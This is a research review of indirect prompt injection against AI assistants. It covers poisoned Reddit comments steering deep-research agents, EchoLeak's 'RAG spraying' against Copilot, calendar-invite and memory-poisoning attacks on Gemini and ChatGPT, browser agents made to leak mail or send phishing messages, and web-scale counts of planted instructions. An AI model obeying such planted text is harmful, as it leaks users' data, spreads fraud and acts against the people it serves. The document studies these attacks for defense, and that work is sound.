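An attacker may not even need to write a text that ranks in search results. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied three open-source agents that carry out many searches and write a long report. They gave the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as canceling a cable subscription or finding a good Mexican restaurant near Austin. Within each topic, the same Reddit threads and other public pages kept turning up even though the questions and searches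 varied. Anyone can add a comment to such a thread, and the comment benefits from the thread's existing place in the search results.

Zhang and colleagues simulated this by adding about 13 words to one frequently retrieved page per topic, without changing the real web. The agents retrieved the altered text in 57% to 76% of runs, and 22% to 37% of all reports mentioned the fictional product or business it promoted. When three pages were altered, the agents retrieved the text in 66% to 88% of runs.

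Some topics gave the attacker almost no useful pages on which to plant text. For questions about weight-loss supplements, hardly any public discussion page came up more than once. Zhang and colleagues suspect that health authorities' websites dominate these results, which would be another case of good documents crowding out planted text.

The researchers had also chosen the pages after seeing what the agents retrieved for these questions. In a separate test with 460 more varied questions about supplements, adapted from real Reddit posts, the agents retrieved the altered text 21.5% of the time and recommended the fictional supplement in 10% of reports. These rates are probably closer to what an attacker could expect when people's questions share a subject but differ in detail.

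An attacker's guess about what users will ask can also be too broad. Chang and colleagues tried an earlier method that pads malicious emails with general introductions to companies, and the search retrieved practically none of them. In *MEMSAD* (2026), planted text with broad wording about computer security did not come up for general-knowledge questions. The outsider's email about parental leave would probably not come up for a question about travel expenses either.

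None of these studies measured how often planted texts were retrieved when their writers had to guess a stranger's questions from public information. A guess would probably be close for a common question, such as the one about parental leave, but not for the one about EnPower.

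## Demonstrations against deployed assistants

The researchers who discovered EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, couldn't know what the recipient would ask Copilot, so they covered many likely questions in one email. Researchers who later attacked Google's Gemini, ChatGPT and several AI browsers mostly relied on requests so common that they hardly had to guess, such as asking what is on today's calendar.

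### EchoLeak and RAG spraying

Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the email's instructions. Its answer caused the employee's browser to send sensitive information to the attacker. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee never had to open the email or click on a link, but they did have to ask Copilot a question.

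Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the team got Copilot to retrieve the email. An attacker could study the target and guess what they will ask Copilot, but Ravia thinks this works relatively poorly because an email about one subject matches only a narrow range of questions.

The team used a method it called "RAG spraying". (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking things up before answering.) Search systems often split a long document into passages and compute an embedding for each one. The team wrote a long email whose passages looked like guides to different workplace subjects, including onboarding, common personnel questions and leave of absence. Every passage contained the same instructions, so a question about any of these subjects could lead the assistant to retrieve them. An attacker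 could also send many short emails, each on a different subject.

Suppose an employee has a 5% chance of asking about any given subject in a month, and the subjects are independent. An email about one subject then has a 5% chance of matching a question that month, while an email about ten has a chance of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of matching at least one.

Spraying is more like making many guesses at once, although Ravia contrasts it with guessing. The passages still had to cover topics employees ask about, but employees almost anywhere are likely to ask about onboarding and leave. The mix of guides might look strange to someone who opened the email, but the attack didn't require anyone to open it.

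Aim Labs reported that Copilot retrieved the sprayed email for questions on various topics, so spraying worked on a real product. But Aim Labs didn't know exactly how Copilot's search worked and gave no retrieval rate for either the sprayed email or a single well-aimed one, and nobody has published how much spraying helped.

The employee's question also affected what the attacker could steal. According to Ravia, EchoLeak could take anything in the model's context, including the chat history and the files retrieved for the question. An employee who asked only about parental leave might have exposed little more than the leave policy, but far more if they had just discussed a merger in the same conversation. The most predictable questions may not expose the most data.

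Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on June 11 (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Its severity score was 9.3, which counts as critical, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind, but "real-world" describes the product targeted, and there are no known victims.

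### Calendar invitations and Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (August 2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair planted instructions for Gemini, mainly in the titles of calendar invitations and sometimes in email subject lines. The instructions took effect when the user asked Gemini about upcoming events or recent mail, so the request did not have to mention any particular subject. When asked about the week's events, Gemini fetched them, read the planted title with the others, and treated it as an instruction.

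A request for this week's events retrieves every event that week, so a planted calendar entry doesn't have to compete with other documents as an email about parental leave does. Getting the entry onto the calendar can be harder. Google Calendar lets users accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep the default setting. They add that an attacker may be a spouse, a boss or a former friend, whom the calendar already treats as known. Such people are also likely to know the victim's habits.

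The researchers call this a "1/2-click" attack because the victim has to act, but only by doing something the average user does several times a day.

Some of the planted instructions made Gemini turn on a boiler, open a window or start a video call, but only after the user thanked it for reading out the events. Others took effect after almost any further message. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an earlier use of a delayed trigger. Rehberger planted false memories about a user through a document whose instructions took effect when the user said something they would probably have said anyway. Gemini then took the remark as the user's own request to save the memories.

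A delayed trigger depends on two habits, so it fires less often than an immediate one. If someone asks about the week's events every weekday morning and thanks the assistant one time in ten, the chance of at least one thank-you that week is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If saying thanks is as much a personal habit as writing "please" was among WildChat users, polite people are at greater risk from this kind of attack.

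Nassi and colleagues list 14 scenarios. Besides those involving the home and the video call, the scenarios include reading out abuse, promoting an investment, deleting calendar events, finding the user's location, and stealing emails or meeting details. The researchers worked only with their own accounts and recorded videos. They didn't carry out every scenario in full. For disinformation they relied on Rehberger's earlier demonstration, and they inferred from attacks they had already shown that phishing and a self-spreading worm were possible.

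### Predictability in a risk formula

Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario by adapting a standard for the security of cars. They scored its impact from negligible to critical, using whichever was worst of the financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. For likelihood they averaged six factors, each scored from 0 to 3:

likelihood = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + preparation time + user interaction) / 6

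A higher score means an easier attack. The user interaction factor scores 3 if the victim has to do nothing, 2 for a frequent request such as showing recent emails, 1 for a rarer request such as showing recent Google Docs, and 0 if the victim has to do a lot, such as typing in personal details. The risk score therefore depends partly on how predictable the user's behavior is.

| Factor | Before defenses | With the proposed defenses |
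|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
| Opportunity | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 (very likely) | 1.17 (unlikely) |

The researchers rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, based on likelihood and impact combined. In their own list, ten of the 14 threats have those ratings, or 71%. They may have counted video streaming twice because they demonstrated it through both the calendar and email, which would make the total 11 of 15, or 73%.

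If the attacks depended on a rare request, the average likelihood score would fall only slightly, from 15/6 to 14/6, and its label would change from "very likely" to "likely". The threats rated critical would drop to very high, but the same ten of the 14 threats would still be rated high or worse.

With averaging, an attack can count as likely even if it depends on something the user almost never does, because easily obtained equipment and quick preparation raise the average. Multiplying the probabilities of each stage, as in the expected harm calculation for the parental leave example, avoids this problem because the expected harm is zero if nobody makes the request, however easy the attack is. But multiplication requires real probabilities, and Nassi and colleagues had only informed judgments about what users often do, not counts.

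The researchers rate the risks as very low to medium with defenses in place. The user interaction score stays at 2 because people ask about their calendars as often as before. The ratings improve only because the researchers expect that an attacker would now need more skill, better equipment, inside knowledge of the defenses and months of preparation.

The researchers estimated this drop in risk for defenses they had proposed themselves, and didn't measure it by attacking Gemini again. The estimate is also fragile, because the new average of 7/6 is just below the cutoff of 1.2 for "unlikely". If preparation took weeks instead of months, the average would rise to 8/6, and most of the threats now rated medium would be high again.

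Google's response was more extensive than most. The researchers reported the attacks on February 22, 2025. In a statement printed in the paper, Google said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of planted instructions before the work became public. It also said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations to test the defenses. The statement calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks and Google had needed to add defenses against them.

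In January 2026, the security company Miggo described another attack through calendar invitations, this time with the instructions in an event's description. According to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026), ordinary questions about the user's schedule could expose private meeting details. Android Authority gives "Am I free on Saturday?" as an example of a question that would trigger the attack. *Researchers Show How Calendar Invites Can Be Weaponized in Google Gemini* (Doyle, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the vulnerability and has since mitigated it. Miggo published this months after Google announced its new defenses, which suggests that the defenses stopped particular attacks but left the general approach open.

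### Page summaries in ChatGPT

People often ask an assistant to summarize the web page they are reading. The user chooses the page, so an attacker only has to get text onto a page that people will want summarized.

*ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on May 29, 2026, tested planted instructions with ChatGPT and the Firefox browser, which can pass an open page to ChatGPT. The researchers added instructions to a software project's description page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to their own page about Kosovo. ChatGPT gave a genuine summary of each page and then added material from the attacker. This material was a fake security alert with a link in one version and a QR code to scan with a phone in another.

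The link or code does no damage until the user follows it. Permiso argues that people are more likely to follow it because the alert appears in ChatGPT's own window and nothing marks it as coming from the page. The genuine summary above the alert probably makes it more convincing too.

Another version made the user's browser load an image from the attacker's server, which revealed the user's IP address and the exact time of the summary. An attacker could plant text on several pages and use this information to learn which ones people ask the assistant about, without access to usage logs.

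Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on April 29. OpenAI first marked the report as not reproducible. It classified a fuller version as not applicable, and later as a duplicate of an issue someone else had already reported, which suggests that OpenAI knew of the underlying problem. Permiso's timeline, which ends on May 29, lists no fix.

### Memories that act later

The attacks through calendars and web pages work only if the planted text is present when the user makes the request. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack on ChatGPT that avoids this requirement. The attacker prepares a file, and the user shares it with ChatGPT once, perhaps to get a summary. Instructions in the file add two rules to ChatGPT's memory. The first is that whenever the user sends a message, ChatGPT should read a particular email from the attacker and follow the instructions in it. The second is that ChatGPT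 should save any sensitive information the user mentions.

ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each question, even in new conversations. Radware also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

The first step requires a user to give the assistant a file from a stranger, which most people don't often do. After that, any message triggers the attack. In a hypothetical case, 1% of the people who receive the file share it with the assistant, and each of them sends 300 messages before anyone notices the new memories. If the model always complies, the attacker averages three successes per recipient. A one-time attack that relied on a request half of the recipients make would average 0.5. This comparison only counts successes, and the later thefts might take less valuable data than the first.

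Radware also tested a simpler attack in which any request involving Gmail led ChatGPT to read a planted email and send out private data. It reported its findings to OpenAI on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed the problems on December 16. Radware told OpenAI that an improved version had succeeded every time, but doesn't say how many attempts it made.

An assistant's memory can also hold false facts. The security company Forcepoint built a travel assistant that could read web pages and remember useful information. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes how the assistant read a planted page, stored a fake travel provider as a fact, and recommended it when someone later asked for travel advice. This was a test system, so it is weaker evidence about commercial assistants than Radware's work, but the attack worked with any question about travel, however the user worded it.

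### AI browsers

An assistant built into a browser can act on any website where the user is logged in. In August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on five such assistants at the Black Hat conference.

One attack worked against Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, when the user asked it to summarize their latest emails. A planted email led Claude to send the contents of the inbox to the attacker and share everything in the user's Google Drive, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. Another attack used a comment under a post on X. When a user asked ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, to do a routine job such as signing them up for a newsletter mentioned in the post, the comment led Atlas to send phishing messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts instead. In a different test, Atlas ordered goods from Amazon for delivery to the attacker.

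An attacker could improve the odds that an assistant reads planted content by commenting on a popular post. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* describes another case, where an invitation that looked like a real meeting request led Perplexity's Comet to hand over a user's password vault.

The vendors responded differently. Anthropic received the report on Claude in December 2025 and January 2026 and classified it as "informative". OpenAI acknowledged the Atlas report in January, and SecurityWeek reported in August that both the Claude and Atlas problems remained unpatched. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to files on the user's computer, but Zenity bypassed the fix twice. Notebookcheck reports that some vendors described the behavior as intended, and an AI browser is indeed supposed to read web content and act on it across accounts. But the attack on Claude worked even in the mode that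 asks the user before acting, so people who had chosen this more cautious setting were exposed too.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Habit | Planted in | Effect | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Copilot) | Asking about common workplace subjects | One long email | Theft of data available to Copilot | Fixed in May 2025 |
| Gemini, 2025 | Asking about events or mail, sometimes then saying thanks | Invitation titles, email subjects | Theft of data, control of home devices, video calls | Several new defenses by June 2025 |
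| Gemini, January 2026 | Asking whether a day is free | An invitation's description | Exposure of private meetings | Mitigated |
| ChatGPhish (ChatGPT) | Summarizing a page | A web page | Fake alerts, links and QR codes | Marked as a duplicate; no fix listed by May 29, 2026 |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | Sharing a file once, then sending any message | A file and an email | Continuing theft of data | Fixed on December 16, 2025 |
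| Claude in Chrome | Summarizing the latest emails | An email | Theft of mail and files | Classified as "informative"; unpatched in August 2026 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Doing a routine job from a post | A comment on X | Phishing messages, an unwanted order | Acknowledged; closure of the browser set for August 9, 2026 |

Only EchoLeak needed its planted text to match the subject of the user's question. In the other demonstrations, the user asks about a source, such as the calendar, the inbox or the open page, and the assistant reads whatever is there.

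The fixes restricted what the assistant could do after reading planted text, or tried to detect the text before the assistant read it. None of them made users less predictable, so an attacker who finds a new way past those defenses can rely on the same habits, as Miggo did with Gemini.

### Real attacks and attackers' interest

A successful demonstration shows that an attack was possible on a particular product, with particular settings, at the time of the test. The vendor may change the model or its defenses soon afterward without announcing it. Researchers also tend to publish the attempts that work. Nassi and colleagues give no success rates, so their videos can't show how often the attacks on Gemini worked.

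Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. That is no reason to doubt the results, several of which the assistants' vendors confirmed, but it may influence which ones they publicize. They may prefer to show an attack that opens a stranger's window, because it makes a better video than one that adds a false appointment, even if real attackers would rather steal emails.

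None of the demonstrations measures how often criminals carry out such attacks. A vendor's statement that it knows of no exploitation is useful evidence, but limited by what the vendor can detect. Aim Labs got Copilot to leave the malicious email out of its references, so an employee who had lost data this way would have had little to report.

Interest in planting memories is better documented. Microsoft (2026) found many real attempts to make assistants remember and recommend particular companies, a practice it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". These attempts use links that open an assistant with a request already filled in. A recommendation that the assistant saves can influence its answer when the user later asks a predictable question, such as which cloud provider to choose. Microsoft's example is closer to covert advertising than to theft, and a count of attempts doesn't show how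 many changed an assistant's memory.

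## Planted instructions found on the public web

Several teams have searched the public web for instructions aimed at AI models and found thousands. Most seem to come from website owners who want to deter or annoy people who use programs to copy their pages. Only a few look like attempts to exploit a user's request.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched these pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as different ways of telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions.

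Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases that attackers use, so a matching phrase doesn't prove that an instruction was planted. The researchers grouped the 27,860 matches by wording and position, inspected them in context, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts.

The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. The additions help describe what people plant, but not how common the practice is, because the researchers collected only pages that matched their search phrases.

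Much of the text is repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted it into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of all instances. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Another appears on about half of the hosts in the collection.

Some of this uniformity comes from the search method, since searching for known phrases turns up text that resembles known examples. The researchers also report that 99% of the instructions are meant to replace the model's current task, but many of their search phrases were commands to do that. The figure covers only the instructions they could find, and it doesn't show how common attackers who write differently are.

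About 70% of the instances are in parts of a page that browsers don't display. These include comments in the page's code, descriptions meant for search engines, and HTTP headers, which are technical information that a server sends along with a page. The share that people can't see rises to about 87% when it includes text that is too small or pale to read, or that sits behind something else.

Planted instructions can also last a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction at that time. However, the sample included only pages that still had instructions in October 2025, so it left out any instructions that had disappeared before then. When the researchers opened pages in January 2026 to check whether the text was visible, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements had disappeared, in some cases because a listing had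 expired or a form had changed.

### What the instructions are for

Khodayari and colleagues inferred the purpose of each instruction from its wording. One instruction can have several purposes, so the categories overlap:

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restricting the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
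| Exposing AI agents that pose as people | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing information | 13 | 10 |

Much disruption is probably self-defense, though the researchers class it as offensive. One of their examples contains a request for random numbers, followed by a statement that any company training a model on the site gives up its intellectual property. Whoever writes such a text is annoyed with AI companies and has no particular user in mind.

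The sources of the instructions support this reading. In the Common Crawl data, 81% of the instructions came from the site's operator. Another 18% were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job postings, and only 2% were in comments and similar user contributions. An outsider would have to use one of these last two routes, unless they broke into a site or published their own.

Promotion, the category closest to the attacks in the experiments, makes up about a tenth of the instances. Even this share depends heavily on a few sites. One host accounts for 541 of the 1,521 promotional instances, and many of its pages include instructions for models to treat it as the authority on its subject.

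### How often models follow them

To measure compliance, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 distinct instructions and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers then checked by hand whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

| Format | Followed the instruction | Failed to give a usable answer |
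|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text complied most often, in 8% of trials. The other groups complied in 2.4% to 3.4% of plain-text trials.

A likely explanation is that plain text removes the signs that a sentence is out of place. HTML shows when a sentence sits in a comment or has a font size of zero, but in plain text the same sentence looks like part of the article. This is another case of confusion between instructions and data, and it suggests that developers who simplify pages before passing them to a model may be removing useful evidence.

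Part of the difference in compliance arises because HTML pages and full responses were often too long for a model to process. Counting only the trials that produced a usable answer raises compliance to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for full responses, still well below the rate for plain text.

The plain-text rate may even underestimate how often models follow instructions they read. Converting a page to plain text normally removes headers, comments and metadata, so some of those trials may not have contained the instruction.

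The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, flagged the planted instruction in 25% of their trials, more often than any other group. In six trials, a model identified the instruction but followed it anyway.

These results apply to typical instructions on the web, which are crude and unrelated to the user's request, such as a command to print random numbers when the user wants a summary. An instruction that fits the task might succeed more often. The models also had no tools in the test, so it couldn't show whether an agent would have sent an email or made a payment.

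### Other counts, including newer ones

Google also searched Common Crawl for phrases typical of planted instructions, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand. It published its findings on April 23, 2026, according to Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*. Google found pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

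The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The researchers saw few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers had not yet made large-scale use of the methods that security researchers published in 2025.

The security company Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and suspected that people were sharing tools.

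Counts from the second half of 2026 cover narrower parts of the web. For *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (2026), Andrews scanned the headers of 217 million responses in Common Crawl and found 7,959 sites whose headers address AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. Most of the other headers addressing agents pointed to a guide or a service for them, according to Human Coders News' *Prompt injection via les en-têtes HTTP* (2026).

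Khodayari and colleagues had found 5,408 instructions in headers in their Common Crawl data, over 30 times as many per page as Andrews found. The gap may come from how the instructions were counted rather than from a decline in the practice. Khodayari and colleagues treated every matching phrase in a header as genuine and counted each page, while Andrews seems to have counted each site. One server setting can add the same header to every page of a site. Many of these instructions may have no effect, because whether a header reaches the model depends on the tool that fetches the page.

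Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 llms.txt files, which some websites provide specifically for AI models. Of these, 3,793 contained mild steering, such as asking a model to focus on certain pages, and 102 contained promotion, such as telling it always to recommend a product. Ten seemed to contain classic prompt injections, but when the researchers read them, they found that six were false alarms and four were jokes or experiments by technically skilled people.

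These counts are not independent. Four of the teams used Common Crawl, so they all miss the pages it lacks. Khodayari and colleagues and the security company Palo Alto Networks also include the same prank among their examples, an instruction for a model to print the word for a vegetable five million times.

### Do attackers choose places by what people will ask?

Routine activity theory predicts that attackers will plant content where it will meet frequent and valuable requests. None of these teams set out to test this, but their cases provide some evidence because a page's content often shows which request its author expected.

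The clearest evidence is in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which describes two campaigns that the security company found by July 2026. In one, an attacker built an imitation of DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service. The attacker used hidden text to instruct models to rank the fake site first for a list of searches they expected people to make, including how to log in to DeBank and whether it is safe.

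The other campaign used a page that looked like documentation for programming software. The attacker filled it with words that programmers use when an installation fails, and added hidden text telling AI agents to fix the error by paying $3 for a license. The same attacker ran about ten similar sites. According to SC Media, these sites asked agents for small payments for things such as settling copyright disputes or downloading market analyses. The names of the linked software projects suggest that the attacker also targeted people who wanted to book a restaurant table or apply for a visa.

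Zscaler describes the software package in the second campaign as fake. Few people would search for it unless they had already seen the attacker's own copy on GitHub, so the attacker partly created the demand, as with the invented terms in the data-void experiment. But the general situation, a programmer asking an agent to fix an error, is very common.

Zscaler tested both campaigns on agents running 26 models. Four models made the payment, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. No model accepted the fake DeBank site when it also had the real site to compare. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it had other web pages but not the official one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had nothing else. This fits the earlier finding that good competing documents matter, though here they also help the model judge a page, in addition to crowding it out. Four in 26 is a share of models, so it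 can't be compared with the compliance rates for individual trials.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes 12 cases that the team saw on real websites. Some of them suggest a guess about requests. An imitation of a betting site claimed to be the only official one in India, which would be relevant to anybody asking where to find it. A page for runners told agents to buy a particular pair of shoes. (This site is also on Zscaler's list, so the two reports partly describe the same attacker.)

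Other planted instructions relied on an organization's routine rather than a user's question. A page selling military glasses contained 24 separate attempts to make an automated reviewer approve a scam advertisement. The attacker could be sure that an advertising platform would check the page, and perhaps that an AI system would do it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working. A personal website similarly contained text telling hiring software that the site's owner was extremely well qualified.

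The remaining cases show little sign that the attackers guessed how people would use an assistant. One was a hidden instruction for any agent that read it to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and others were instructions to delete a database. Almost no user request would naturally lead to either action. Across all of Unit 42's detections, the most common aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by destroying data, at 14.2%. Unit 42 doesn't say how many detections these percentages represent.

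Over 60 days, a Microsoft study found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in links that open an AI assistant with a request already filled in. Typically, a button offers to summarize an article, and the prompt behind it also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All of the companies were real businesses, in fields such as finance, health and legal services, and free tools had made the links easy to add to a website.

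This practice relies on people liking summaries and on the likelihood that somebody who reads an article on cryptocurrency will ask about cryptocurrency again. The button supplies the first request, so the company doesn't have to guess how the reader will word it. But a company would put such a button on its own blog anyway, so little can be inferred from the location about how the company chose it. Microsoft's story about a finance chief who asks for a comparison of cloud providers is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that anyone has targeted that question.

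Some employers plant instructions as a defense. Khodayari and colleagues found job postings that tell any AI assistant writing an application to include a telltale phrase. The employer expects applicants to give the posting to an assistant, and an attacker would reason the same way. Instructions that candidates planted to promote themselves were rarer, with 48 instances on 23 hosts.

| Case | Request or routine it could meet | Sign that the author chose it for this |
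|---|---|---|
| Fake DeBank site | Logging in, checking whether DeBank is safe | Strong: the hidden text lists the searches |
| Fake programming documentation | Fixing an installation error | Strong, though the attacker invented the software |
| Fake betting site | Finding the official site | Moderate |
| Shoes on a page for runners | Buying running shoes | Moderate |
| Scam advertisement | An advertising platform's review | Strong, but the routine is an organization's |
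| Trap in a job posting | Writing an application | Strong, but the purpose is defensive |
| "Summarize" buttons | A summary now, advice on the subject later | Moderate: the company uses its own site |
| Order to send $5,000 | None in particular | Weak |
| Random numbers in headers | Any automated visit | None |

Some attackers plan around what people ask AI assistants, and the most carefully planned cases involve money. Such cases are a very small part of what researchers have found. Most planted instructions appear where they do because their authors control the website.

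The wider patterns don't clearly support the prediction either. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted instructions on the 10,000 most popular websites, and comparatively low rates on banking and air travel sites, where requests ought to be valuable to attackers. Rates were higher for job listings, shopping and web hosting. Popular sites and banks probably control their pages more tightly. That would fit the theory's idea of guardians, but it would also mean that these rates can't show which sites attackers would choose if they could plant instructions anywhere.

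Only four of the more than half a million files that Common Crawl examined contained a real injection. The prediction might have held here too, since websites usually keep this file at the same address and there have been calls for AI agents to fetch it. However, outsiders usually can't edit the file, and the same article cites an Ahrefs study in which 97% of such files had received no requests, so attackers had good reason to ignore them.

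No one has yet published a comparison of planted texts with the demand and competition for each topic, which a fair test would need.

### What these searches miss

Keyword searches find carelessly planted instructions more easily than careful ones. To avoid detection, an attacker can use another language, disguise the wording, or have the page assemble the text only after it loads. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound for these reasons. A search for commands would also miss false statements, such as short comments recommending a fictional product, which worked in the experiment with Reddit threads.

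A search that misses carefully written instructions can greatly understate how common they are. Suppose the web contains 1,000 crude instructions and 100 careful ones, and a search finds 90% of the crude ones but only 5% of the careful ones. The researchers would find 900 crude instructions and five careful ones, so careful instructions would seem to make up about 0.6% of the total, when the true share is about 9%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

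An attacker can also show the planted text only to AI agents and serve everyone else a harmless page, much as some watering-hole sites attack only selected visitors. An archive's crawler would save the harmless version.

Public crawls leave out private material. Common Crawl doesn't log in to websites, so it contains no mailboxes, calendars or company files, and very little social media. The outsider's email about parental leave would not appear in any of these counts, however many people had received it. Most demonstrated attacks that stole private data through commercial assistants used an email, an invitation or a shared file, so the searches have their weakest coverage in the places where those attacks happen.

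Companies that handle email can examine messages that no public crawl can reach. Microsoft found its 50 prompts by examining links in email traffic, but it counted only links to assistants, not instructions in the messages themselves. Until an email provider or an assistant's vendor publishes a count of those instructions, the rarity of planted instructions on the public web is almost no evidence of how common they are in people's inboxes.

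## Randomization as a defense

An attacker who plants content in advance has to guess what an assistant will do later, so one possible defense is to make the assistant harder to predict. The idea comes from physical security, where guards who vary their patrols do better against an intruder who watches them first.

### Unpredictable patrols

Researchers study this problem with security games, mathematical models in which a defender has too few guards to cover every target and an attacker chooses where to strike. For example, an airport might have two terminals and one patrol. A successful attack is worth 2 to the attacker at terminal A and 1 at terminal B, and an attacker who meets the patrol gets nothing.

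| Where the patrol goes | Attacker's average gain at A | Attacker's average gain at B |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 1 |
| A or B, by a daily coin toss | 1 | 0.5 |
| A on a random two-thirds of days, otherwise B | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An attacker who has watched the patrol picks the terminal with the higher expected payoff. That payoff is 1 under either of the first two plans but only 0.67 under the last. The coin toss is no better than standing still because it guards both terminals equally, even though terminal A is worth more.

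A defender who commits to the best randomized plan, and lets the attacker observe it, does at least as well as in any equilibrium where both sides choose at the same time (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*). This is because the defender could always commit to the plan they would have used in that equilibrium.

Los Angeles International Airport began randomizing police patrols in 2007 with a system called ARMOR. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the police used it for ten years. Attacks on airports are too rare to measure whether ARMOR prevented any, though police seized more guns and drugs after it started. Better evidence comes from a 21-day trial on the Los Angeles subway in 2013, in which patrols planned with a similar method caught significantly more fare evaders than the usual patrols. Some of that gain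 may have come from sending officers to better places rather than from unpredictability.

An airport attacker usually gets one try and may be arrested, while somebody who plants content can try it on thousands of users and loses almost nothing when it fails. Korzhyk and colleagues found that this kind of difference matters to the defender. If the attacker can hit only one target, the defender's best plan against an attacker who watches is, under certain conditions, also a good plan against one who doesn't. This often stops being true when the attacker can hit several targets at once, so the defender then needs to know how much the attacker can see.

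An assistant also can't randomize what its users want. An employee who asks about parental leave needs an answer about parental leave. The assistant can vary only its own behavior: how it words its searches, which documents it reads, when it runs scheduled tasks, how it marks text in the prompt and how its browser looks to websites.

### Rewording searches and masking words

Chang and colleagues tested rewording by having a small language model write five versions of each question. Retrieval of the tuned text fell only slightly in most of their collections, but in the medical research collection it dropped to about 44%.

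The researchers then let the attacker prepare for rewording. They tuned each planted text to the average embedding of several versions of a question and tested it on different versions. The retrieval rate for planted texts recovered in every collection. In MS MARCO it reached 79.1%, higher than the 69.8% they measured with no defense.

Rewording the question does so little because a new wording with the same meaning barely changes the question's embedding, which stays close to that of the outsider's email. A wording different enough that the search no longer retrieves the email might well fail to retrieve the official policy too.

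Masking changes the documents instead of the question, replacing some of their tokens with a placeholder to try to remove the ones an attacker added to get a document retrieved. When Chang and colleagues masked ten random tokens in each planted text in their finance collection, the search still retrieved the text every time. This is expected, because if ten of a text's 200 tokens are tuned, masking ten at random removes only half a tuned token on average. Masking the tuned tokens themselves did reduce retrieval, but they are hard to find because they can be anywhere in the text and are often ordinary words such as "business". A false personnel notice that matches the question without any tuning has no such tokens to mask.

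### Reading a random selection of documents

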